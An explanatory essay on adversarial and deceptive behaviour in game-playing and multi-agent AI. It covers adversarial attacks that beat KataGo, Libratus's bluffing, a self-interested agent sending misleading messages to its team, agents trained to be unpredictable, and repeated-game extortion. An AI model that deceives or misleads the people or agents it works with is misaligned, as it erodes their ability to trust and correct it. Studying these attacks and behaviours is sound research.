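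In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo*, the program's creator suggests that the network misjudges rings of stones because it applies patterns learned from ordinary groups. Whether a group survives depends on its "eyes", or enclosed spaces. By a common rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This usually works, but it can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Wu thinks the network has seen too few rings to learn the exception.

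Some forms of self-play provably lead to an unexploitable policy. In fictitious play, for example, each player repeatedly switches to a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In finite two-player zero-sum games, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium. But the proof assumes exact best responses and unlimited time, while programs such as KataGo take a finite number of small steps toward moves that seem to work better against their own play. An exact best response to KataGo would do at least as much damage as the ring attack, which Wang and colleagues needed more than 2,200 GPU-days of training aimed at KataGo's weaknesses to find.

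### Retraining against known attacks

Developers can retrain a program to resist a known attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, the attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way. At 100,000 visits, it won 7 of 40 games.

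Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own retraining, which had grown to include more ring positions. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which they repeatedly trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then retrained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network processes the board mainly in small neighbourhoods, so KataGo's designer had suspected that it couldn't follow a long ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The new program reached the level of top human players when given enough search.

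All three defended programs lost to newly trained attackers.

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
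| After nine rounds | Ring, by the same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, then couldn't take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The attack worked less well against deeper search, but it showed that rings were not the only weakness. The other attacks were variations on the ring. Human players have no more trouble with one variation than another, but the retrained networks had to learn them almost case by case.

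The arms race did provide some protection. The final network beat all eight earlier attackers it had trained against, and the fresh attacker had little success once the network searched more deeply. But that attacker had used less than 5% as much computing as its victim, and the ninth attacker still won 42% of its games against a very deep search. Tseng and colleagues also found that, within the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Because learning to resist a given attack takes relatively little computing, a large enough supply of varied attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but finding them all would take much more.

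A defence can look better than it is if nobody trains a new attacker against it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They tested it against the original ring attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. It lost 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network trained in the same way, which suggests that the mixed network handles rings better. But the original attacker had also won only 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer before Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker. The retrained attacker won 78%, though the transformer searched far more in those games.

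Attack methods are also improving. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to write rewards for the attacker, tailored to a particular victim's weaknesses. The attacker receives extra rewards in situations where influencing the victim is most useful. These attacks succeeded more often than those produced by earlier ways of training adversarial policies.

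In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the size of the ring, the shapes inside it and the fights around it can combine in too many ways to supply examples of them all. KataGo adopted transformer networks in 2026, and AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. This is a gain in ordinary strength, but measuring how exploitable the networks are would require training new attackers against them. Using a transformer was not enough to protect the program that Tseng and colleagues built.

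## Bluffing and misleading messages

KataGo lost because it misjudged positions that both players could see in full. When players hold private information, one of them can gain by misleading even an opponent who makes no mistakes. In poker, the standard example, a player who bets heavily only with strong cards shows everyone else when to fold. Brown and Sandholm (2018) point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that bluffing all the time is also a poor strategy, since opponents can then call. The value of a bet therefore depends on how often the player makes it with each kind of hand.

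### How often to bluff

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse a simple version of the problem. The pot holds 1 unit. One player, the bettor, has either the best hand or nothing, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can bet an amount b or check, in which case the better hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the other player, the caller, either folds and gives up the pot or calls by matching the bet.

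With the best hand, the bettor should always bet, because it cannot lose. The harder question is how often to bet with nothing. Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling wins 1 + b against a bluff and loses b against the best hand, while folding wins and loses nothing further. The caller is indifferent when

$$q(1+b) = (1-q)\,b, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{b}{1+2b}.$$

If bluffs were rarer than this, the caller should always fold, and the best hand would win only the pot. More frequent bluffs would all lose, because the caller should then always call.

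The caller has a similar problem. Let c be the probability of a call. A bluff wins 1 when the caller folds and loses b when the caller calls, so the bettor is indifferent about bluffing when

$$(1-c) = c\,b, \quad\text{so}\quad c = \frac{1}{1+b}.$$

The table compares a bet the size of the pot with one ten times as large, and with never bluffing at all.

| | Never bluffing | b = 1 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
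| Share of bets that are bluffs | 0 | 1/3 | 10/21, or 48% |
| How often the caller calls | never | 1/2 | 1/11, or 9% |
| Average winnings with the best hand | 1 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| Average winnings with nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bluffs earn nothing on average, but they give the caller a reason to call sometimes, which makes the best hand worth more. Suppose the bettor has the best hand a quarter of the time. Playing honestly earns 0.25 of the pot on average, while bluffing at the right rate earns 0.375 with pot-sized bets and 0.48 with bets of ten times the pot. With pot-sized bets, this bettor should bluff with one in six of its empty hands, a figure that also appears in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*.

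In this game, the bettor should always bet the maximum, and the same amount with both kinds of hand so that the size doesn't reveal which one they hold. But the benefit of betting more shrinks as bets grow, because the best hand can never average more than 2. With two betting rounds, Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas show that a bettor with 10 units to spend should bet about 1.8 units and then 8.2, which is 1.8 times the pot each time. The best hand then earns 2.70 on average, compared with 1.91 from betting all 10 units at once.

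The formulas apply as long as the bettor holds the best hand no more than two-thirds of the time with b = 1, or 11/21 of the time with b = 10. Above those limits, the bettor can bet every hand and the caller should always fold.

These are minimax strategies, so the bettor loses nothing if the caller knows exactly how often it bluffs. The caller still can't tell whether a particular bet is a bluff.

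### Libratus and its very large bets

Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, applied the same logic to two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four top professionals. It won about $1.8 million in total, an average of $14.70 per hand, or 0.147 times the big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets, set at $100).

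Libratus learned its basic strategy through self-play, using an algorithm called Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation. At each decision point, the algorithm keeps a score called regret for every action, which measures how much more that action would have earned than the program's usual mix of actions. It then chooses actions with higher regret more often. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, calls Libratus neural-network-based, but the original Libratus paper mentions a neural network only as part of DeepStack, a rival program.

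In the simple betting game, if the caller folds too often, the bettor's regret for not bluffing would grow, so the bettor would tend to bluff more. The caller's regret for folding would then grow, so the caller would tend to call more, which would make bluffing less profitable. Play may swing back and forth, but the players' average strategies approach the equilibrium percentages.

Full no-limit hold'em was too large to solve this way, so Brown and Sandholm first solved a simplified version. It allowed only certain bet sizes and sorted the 2.4 billion possible card combinations in the final betting round into 1.25 million groups. During play, Libratus recalculated its strategy for the later rounds in finer detail, searching for one that would leave the opponent no better off than the original strategy did, whatever cards the opponent held.

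This also let Libratus respond to unfamiliar bets without rounding them to the nearest size it knew. In a small form of poker where Brown and Sandholm could calculate exploitability exactly, a program that rounded bets could lose 1.465 big blinds per hand to a worst-case opponent. Computing a new response to the actual bet reduced this to 0.119. Overnight, Libratus also computed responses to a few opening-round bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that it had been rounding.

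Human players typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, according to Sandholm and Brown (2017) in the public question-and-answer session *Science AMA Series*. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalled even larger bets, of around $10,000 into pots of $100 to $200. Experts holding the second-best possible hand would sometimes think for five minutes about whether to call.

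The betting game helps explain why they found this so hard. When the bettor has either the best hand or nothing, the second-best hand is worth no more than a mediocre one, since both beat every bluff and lose to every real hand. Against a balanced bet of ten times the pot, calling and folding have the same average payoff. Thinking longer doesn't help the player choose between them unless the player spots an imbalance in the bettor's strategy.

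In real poker, unlike in the simple game, the caller may have the best hand. Raising the bet from one pot to ten adds only 0.41 to the best hand's average winnings in the simple game, but it puts ten times as much at risk if the caller is stronger. Very large bets therefore make most sense when the opponent is unlikely to have a winning hand. Brown similarly said in the interview that they work in the right situations and with the right balance of hands. Many professionals had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players.

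Nobody specified how often Libratus should bluff, so its bluffing was emergent, but its bet sizes were partly a design choice. Brown and Sandholm took most of the sizes in the simplified game from those common in earlier poker programs, and an algorithm selected some of the others.

Libratus also bluffed without modeling its opponents. It did not use their timing, statistics on their habits or the cards they revealed. Each evening the professionals received a log of every hand Libratus had held, including its bluffs, but they still lost. A strategy close to minimax should produce this result, though 20 days may have been too short for the professionals to find its remaining weaknesses.

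### Messages that mislead a team

A poker player who bluffs loses money when someone calls, but agents that share a communication channel can often send false information without penalty. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when one member of a cooperative team starts to maximize only its own reward.

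They first trained the whole team to maximise its total reward. Each agent saw only its immediate surroundings on a grid. A neural network turned what it saw into a list of numbers, which the agent sent to others within range. The agents learned what to send and how to use what they received, and communication improved the team's results in all three tasks:

- **Coverage.** Six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid with obstacles. An agent earns a point for entering a cell that no agent has visited.
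- **Split coverage.** The six agents start in the left half of the grid, but only new cells in the right half earn points. A single gap connects the two halves.
- **Path planning.** Sixteen agents move around a 12-by-12 warehouse, where no two can occupy the same cell. Each earns a point for every step it spends at its own destination.

Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one agent with a self-interested one and froze the rest of the team. They trained the new agent both with and without the ability to send messages. Finally, they let the team resume training. The table gives the average return per agent.

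| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Self-interested agent, unable to send | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Self-interested agent, able to send | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Rest of the team, while it sends | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Rest of the team, after retraining | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

The self-interested agent's return was 128%, 229% and 112% higher when it could send messages. The path-planning gain is the least certain because the agent's results without messages varied widely.

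Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages. The network worked well for the cooperative agents but poorly for the self-interested agent, whose messages misrepresented which cells it had covered or, in path planning, its destination. Its frozen teammates still read messages in the old code, so they could be misled even if the agent had just invented a new code, which would also explain the poor reconstructions. The agents' internal estimates of which cells the team had covered did become much less accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.38 in one set of examples and from 0.93 to 0.42 in another.

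Blumenkamp and Prorok stress that self-interested agents are "simply programmed to disregard other agents' rewards" and have no goal of harming the others. In a control experiment, they put the self-interested agent alone in one half of a divided grid, where it could still exchange messages with the team but didn't compete with it for cells. Its ability to send messages then made no difference to any agent's results. Indifference to others was enough to produce misleading messages only when the agents competed for the same cells or routes.

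The training method made this outcome easier to reach, however. The self-interested agent n updated its network parameters θₙ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_n} \log \pi_j(a_j \mid z)\, A_n(s)\Big].$$

Here π_j is the probability that agent j takes its action a_j given all the agents' observations z, and Aₙ measures how much better things went for agent n than expected. Because the sum covers every agent, the update directly strengthens messages that lead teammates to benefit n. The update also requires access to the teammates' networks during training, which an outside attacker would usually lack.

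The self-interested agent also benefited from facing a frozen team. Once the team could learn again, it recovered most of its losses, and the self-interested agent earned 32.9, 10.4 and 5.6 in the three tasks, less than it had earned without any messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at once to future work. The repeated attacks on retrained Go programs suggest that a self-interested agent might find new ways to mislead the team if it could also keep learning.

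### Training an agent to be hard to predict

Developers can also reward deception on purpose. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, trained agents to perform a task while preventing an observer from predicting their actions. After each episode, their system fits a small decision tree to part of the agent's behaviour and tests how well the tree predicts the rest. The agent's final reward is

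$$R = \big[(1-\lambda)R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(1-2A)\big](H-T),$$

where A is the tree's accuracy, from 0 to 1, H is the maximum length of an episode and T is the step at which it ended. The weight λ sets how much the agent gains from being unpredictable. At λ = 0 it cares only about the task, and at λ = 1 the task result no longer counts.

In one environment, the agent crosses a grid toward a goal while an opponent that doesn't know where the goal is tries to block the agent with obstacles. In the other, a "minnow" tries to get past a "shark" that always steers straight at it. Moderate weights, around 0.8 on the grid and 0.5 for the minnow, gave the best balance. Higher weights tended to make the agents erratic and less successful. One minnow trained with a weight of 0.5 swam briefly toward the shark, weaved a little and then slipped past. Shymanski and colleagues compare this to baiting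 a predator.

An agent could also lower the tree's accuracy just by acting more randomly. To test this, the researchers added noise to an ordinary minnow until its actions were as random on average as those of the minnow trained at 0.5. The noisy minnow was still easier to predict, so the trained one had learned something more structured than random movement.

That result does not yet show deception. The trees were deliberately simple, so a complicated policy could make their predictions wrong without giving anyone a false belief. The sharks and obstacle-placing opponents followed fixed rules and never used the trees' predictions. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if the opponents learned.

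They also describe the deception as emergent. The minnow's route was emergent in the sense that nobody specified it, but SAD-RL explicitly rewarded the agent for being hard to predict. Libratus and the self-interested teammate received no such reward. This difference matters for preventing deception. Setting λ to zero removes the deception reward from SAD-RL, but Blumenkamp and Prorok had no such reward to remove. They would have had to change something else, such as the competition for cells, the agent's indifference to its teammates or the team's inability to adapt.

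### Is an equilibrium bluff deceptive?

When both players in the betting game play optimally, the caller correctly believes that a third of pot-sized bets are bluffs, so it's not obvious that the bettor is deceiving anyone. Sobel (2019) notes in *Lying and Deception in Games* that if deception means leading people to beliefs that are irrational given what they know, it can't happen in equilibrium.

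Sobel prefers a definition that compares a message with the alternatives. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have brought the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. More precisely, write μ(· | m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m. When the truth is θ, m is deceptive if there is another message n, after which the receiver thinks θ possible, such that

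$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho,$$

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all. In other words, m has the same effect as n with some falsehood mixed in.

By this standard, a bluff is deceptive. If a bettor with nothing checks, the caller knows the bettor has nothing, because the best hand always bets. After a pot-sized bet, the caller thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the bettor has nothing. The same bet with the best hand isn't deceptive, since checking would have falsely convinced the caller that the bettor had nothing.

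The functional view of manipulation leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. A bluff wins only if the opponent folds in response, and against an opponent who calls every bet, the bluffer loses b each time.

Sobel distinguishes lying from deception. A lie requires a message with an accepted meaning that the sender believes to be false. A poker bet has no accepted meaning, so a bluff isn't a lie. The false messages in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment come closer to lies, because the team's training had established what each message meant. Language models use ordinary words, so they can make statements that are false in the usual sense. Agents can also deceive by omission, as when a Diplomacy program stops answering an ally it is about to attack.

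Philosophers' definitions tend to be stricter. Sobel reports that every definition in a leading overview requires someone to cause a false belief intentionally. An equilibrium bluff does not clearly meet this requirement, because the caller's estimate of one in three is accurate. However, a player who folds because they feel sure they are beaten does have a false belief about that hand.

Intent is even harder to find in Libratus, whose bluffing was a response to opponents' behavior only during training. If its practice opponent in self-play had never folded, the algorithm would have learned not to bluff. But it didn't track its opponents' habits during a match, so it would probably have kept bluffing against someone who never folded.

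*The Moral Poker Face* treats bluffing as a type of deception and examines when it is morally acceptable. It argues that poker differs from everyday life partly because poker players know bluffing is part of the game. The cooperative agents in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment had no comparable warning, because they had learned to use messages while communicating only with teammates trained to maximise the same total reward.

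## When cooperating pays for a selfish agent

The self-interested agent in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment profited from misleading its teammates only while they couldn't adapt. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before, so an agent that cares only about its own reward may do best by cooperating.

### The value of another round

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In a repeated game, the discount factor γ can represent the chance of another round after each one. A partner playing the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects forever.

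Write T for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3) and P for mutual defection (1). An agent that always cooperates gets R in every round. An agent that defects gets T once and P from then on, since cooperating with a partner that always defects would earn it nothing. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \ge T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

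Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it is better only if the expected number of later rounds is less than one. At γ = 0.9, the expected number is nine, and cooperating is worth 30 points against 14 for defecting. At γ = 0.4, it is two-thirds, and cooperating is worth 5 points against about 5.67 for defecting. Lowering γ therefore ends cooperation even though the agent's goal and its partner's strategy stay the same.

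Grim trigger ends cooperation for good after one defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so a player that has defected can restore cooperation by cooperating once while the partner defects. This allows a third plan, alternating between defecting and cooperating. One of the three plans in the table is always a best response to tit-for-tat.

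| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, starting with defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.81 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.32 |

When the chance of another round is 0.6, cooperating is the best response to grim trigger but not to tit-for-tat, because an agent can gain by defecting against tit-for-tat every other round. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat keeps a selfish partner cooperating only if the chance of another round is at least 2/3.

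Tit-for-tat does better than grim trigger when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points per round until another mistake occurs. Two grim-trigger players would fall to 1 point per round. A variant called generous tit-for-tat avoids a long run of alternating defections by sometimes cooperating after the other player defects.

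### When the last round is known

These calculations assume that another round is always possible. If both players know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds, nothing that happens in round 100 can be punished or rewarded later, so both should defect. In round 99, each knows that the other will defect in the next round anyway, so cooperating gains nothing and both should defect again. The same argument applies to round 98 and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It leaves each player with 100 points instead of the 300 they could have had by cooperating in every round.

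The argument assumes that both players know when the game ends and expect each other to follow the same reasoning. Learning agents could reach a similar result without reasoning. If an agent can observe the round number, training will tend to make it defect in the last round, because defecting earns more there. Once its partner does the same, cooperating in the second-to-last round no longer increases its reward, and defection can spread to earlier rounds. Without the round number, an agent can't treat the last round differently.

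### Many equilibria, but little cooperation

An uncertain ending has the opposite problem of allowing too many outcomes. According to the folk theorem, almost any pair of average payoffs the game allows can arise in equilibrium if the future matters enough and each player gets more than it could guarantee alone. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1. The players could therefore cooperate and get 3 each. Or one could always cooperate while the other defects every second round, for averages of 1.5 and 4, with permanent defection as the penalty for departing from this pattern. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, however long the game lasts. As Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

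Independent learners usually end up in mutual defection, even when cooperation could be sustained. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners whose policies set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners could therefore have learned tit-for-tat. Each received a reward of −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The discount factor was 0.96, far above the 1/2 needed to sustain cooperation with those rewards. Over 50 training runs, the learners averaged −1.98 per round. A lack of data can't explain the failure, because they had the exact gradient, meaning the direction in which a small change to their policy would raise their return fastest.

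Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis helps explain it. They use a version of the game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. A player cooperates with probability p if the other cooperated in the last round and with probability q if the other defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the player responds to cooperation. If player 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds over the long run, player 2 cooperates in a share q₂ + r₂x₁, so player 1's average payoff is

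$$b\,(q_2 + r_2 x_1) - c\,x_1 = b\,q_2 + (b\,r_2 - c)\,x_1.$$

Cooperating more raises the agent's payoff only if r₂ is greater than c/b. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c = 1 and raises the other player's by b = 2. If the partner cooperates 70% of the time after the agent cooperates and 40% after it defects, r₂ is 0.3. Each extra act of cooperation then loses the agent 1 and gains it only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average, so the gradient points toward cooperating less.

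At the start of training, a random policy is on average no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so most partners fall short of the threshold. Both learners usually drift toward always defecting, where r is zero and a small move toward cooperation doesn't help. Each update accounts for how the partner's current policy will respond in later rounds, but not for how learning will change that policy. Learning rules that also account for this change can escape mutual defection. Wolfe and Plotkin's players maximise their average payoff over an infinitely long game, so a short horizon isn't the cause here.

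### When selfish learners do cooperate

The same simple learners can do better in a large population if their learning rates vary widely. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 of them, each playing against all the others and following its own gradient. The agents all ended up always defecting when they learned at the same rate, but with widely varying rates the population approached generous tit-for-tat and earned almost as much as if everyone had always cooperated.

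In both populations, agents first learned to stop forgiving defections. The fast learners also became less likely to reciprocate cooperation, but some slow learners still reciprocated when almost no agents forgave. By then, cooperating with these slow learners earned agents more than defecting, which gradually led the others back to cooperation. Small random errors in learning also led to cooperation in a population where all agents learned at the same rate, but two agents with such errors who played only each other still ended up defecting.

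Some pairs do learn to cooperate. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied two copies of a Q-learner that share one table of estimated values and remember the last round. They proved that, with suitable starting estimates and little exploration, the copies can move from always defecting to a cooperative strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

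The switch to cooperation depends on an optimistic starting table, which overestimates the value of cooperating after mutual defection. As the copies keep defecting, their estimate for defection falls until it is lower than their estimate for cooperation. Because they share a table, both cooperate at the same time, so neither is exploited. They then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until the estimated value of defecting after cooperation also falls, and then they keep cooperating.

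This result doesn't carry over to the standard payoffs. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the punishment for a defection lasts only one round, so cooperation is stable only if

$$\gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, γ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The proof also relies on self-play. Bertrand and colleagues report that separate learners still cooperated most of the time in earlier simulations, but leave a proof for that case to future work.

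### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a matrix game, an agent cooperates by making a single choice, but outside such games it may have to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two games to study this. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game in which whole policies, rather than single moves, count as cooperation or defection, and the returns from playing these policies against one another satisfy the conditions for a social dilemma.

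In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple grows back some time after an agent takes it. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Removing a rival earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When either wolf catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close by.

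The agents were independent deep Q-learners, each with its own small neural network. After 40 million steps of Gathering, agents fired more often in settings where apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the victim for longer. When apples were plentiful, agents had little reason to fight. In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for group captures and a wider capture area led to more joint hunting. Some wolves found each other before looking for prey, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

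Leibo and colleagues checked whether these games contained dilemmas by playing policies trained in peaceful and aggressive settings against one another and recording the average returns. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Agents had reason to defect out of greed, because attacking a peaceful agent gave the attacker more apples. They also had reason to defect out of fear, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got no time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents took turns removing each other and so each got some. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with games in which agents had only one of these reasons to defect.

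Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. In Gathering, this was true at every level of scarcity tested, according to *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary published by DeepMind. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that greater capacity helped agents learn whichever behaviour was more complicated. In Gathering that was aggression, because an agent can collect apples while largely ignoring its rival, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack it was cooperation, because coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone. The default networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units each, so the experiment is weak evidence of how capacity affects cooperation in today's much larger models.

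In both games, more patient agents, those with higher discount factors, defected more. This seems to contradict the threshold for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that threshold assumes that the partner will punish defection later. The agents saw only the current frame of the game, so they couldn't punish a rival for an earlier attack once it was behaving peacefully. Without such retaliation, caring more about the future can make defection more attractive. In Gathering, for example, firing at a rival takes time now but brings extra apples later.

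### Choosing a partner

An agent that can choose its partners can also respond to defection by playing with someone else. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) first studied 32 deep Q-learners that could not choose their partners. They linked the agents in networks and matched them at random with their neighbours. Before each game, an agent saw its opponent's previous move, even if that move was against someone else.

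Agents in densely connected networks mostly ended in mutual defection. Son and colleagues suggest that having many neighbours works like a shorter horizon, because an agent is less likely to face the same strategy twice in a row. This can't be the whole explanation, because mutual defection also became more common when random links shortened the paths between agents but the average number of neighbours stayed at four. Perhaps the shorter paths let defection spread faster.

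Son and colleagues then let each agent choose its partner from the whole population. Mutual cooperation became common, although random matching in dense networks had mostly led to defection. Agents with cooperative records attracted partners. Defectors often chose partners that retaliated, and this gave the defectors a reason to change.

Cooperation spread more slowly when agents saw more of an opponent's history. When they saw only the last move, it spread within about 50,000 rounds. When they saw the last five or ten, it reached a similar level but took about twice as long. The longer history helped defectors pick out agents that would not retaliate, because unconditional cooperators had almost no defections on their records, while retaliators had some.

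Telling agents who their opponent was had a larger effect. When agents saw an identity code and only one previous move, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions, averaged over 20 training runs. With five or ten previous moves, it stayed above 50%, and the difference from runs without identities was no longer statistically significant.

This seems odd, because recognising a partner should make it easier to reward or punish them. Son and colleagues explain it by how much each side had to learn. With identity codes, an agent can learn a separate response to each opponent. Few agents choose to play with a known defector, so a defector needs to learn only how to exploit the partner it picks. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn to retaliate against each defector among them. A longer record lets the cooperator learn a general response to defection instead. This explanation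 fits the results, but the experiment didn't directly measure how much each side had to learn. It also leaves open whether agents that learn faster, or can already generalise across opponents, would have the same problem.

### Why cooperation stops

An agent can stop cooperating even though its goal hasn't changed, for example because its horizon has shortened. If the chance of another round falls from 0.9 to 0.4, or the agents learn which round will be the last, the future rewards of cooperating no longer outweigh the gain from defecting now.

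The payoffs may also change while the horizon stays the same. At γ = 0.6, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worth 7.5 and defecting is worth 6.5. If mutual defection starts to pay 2 instead of 1, perhaps because both players have found a better fallback, defecting is worth 8. Scarcity also changed the payoffs in Gathering, though Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained under different conditions rather than making apples scarce partway through a partnership.

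Cooperation may also end because the partner becomes exploitable. If the partner cooperates unconditionally, then at γ = 0.9 defecting forever gives a discounted return of 50, while cooperating gives 30. Lengthening the game would restore cooperation that ended because the horizon was too short, but here it would only increase the gain from defection. To restore cooperation in this case, the partner has to start retaliating again.

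Successful cooperation can make partners exploitable. In Wolfe and Plotkin's mixed population, where the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, agents became more forgiving as cooperation spread. Once they forgave about half of all defections, several agents began to reciprocate less and exploit the others. Most of the population then became less forgiving, and all but one of the exploiters went back to reciprocating fully. The last one alternated between exploiting the others more and less as they adjusted, while the population slowly settled near generous tit-for-tat.

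## Shaping how an opponent learns

Most of the exploiters in Wolfe and Plotkin's mixed population lost their advantage once their partners adjusted. An agent that can anticipate such adjustments can also try to steer them, which is called opponent shaping. In the simplest form, the shaper doesn't have to learn. It plays a fixed strategy against which the other player does best by cooperating on poor terms.

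### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Call a player's surplus the amount by which its average payoff exceeds the 1 point per round from mutual defection. With s_X as the extortioner's average payoff and s_Y as the opponent's, the extortioner can enforce

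$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1),$$

where χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 3, the extortioner gets three quarters of any joint surplus and the opponent gets one quarter.

One strategy with this factor cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the opponent, and 0 after mutual defection. The table shows why the strategy works.

| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | First minus three times second | Change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating |
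|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | From 1 to 11/13, or −4/26 |
| Only the opponent defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | From 1 to 1/2, or −13/26 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | From 0 to 7/26, or +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The change in the last column is always 1/26 of the number before it. The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so these changes average zero over a long game. The numbers in the fourth column must then average zero too, which is the extortion equation. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy, so a longer memory or rapid changes of tactics don't help the opponent. Press and Dyson derived the result using determinants, which is why the wider family is called "zero-determinant strategies". Tit-for-tat belongs to this family, with χ = 1.

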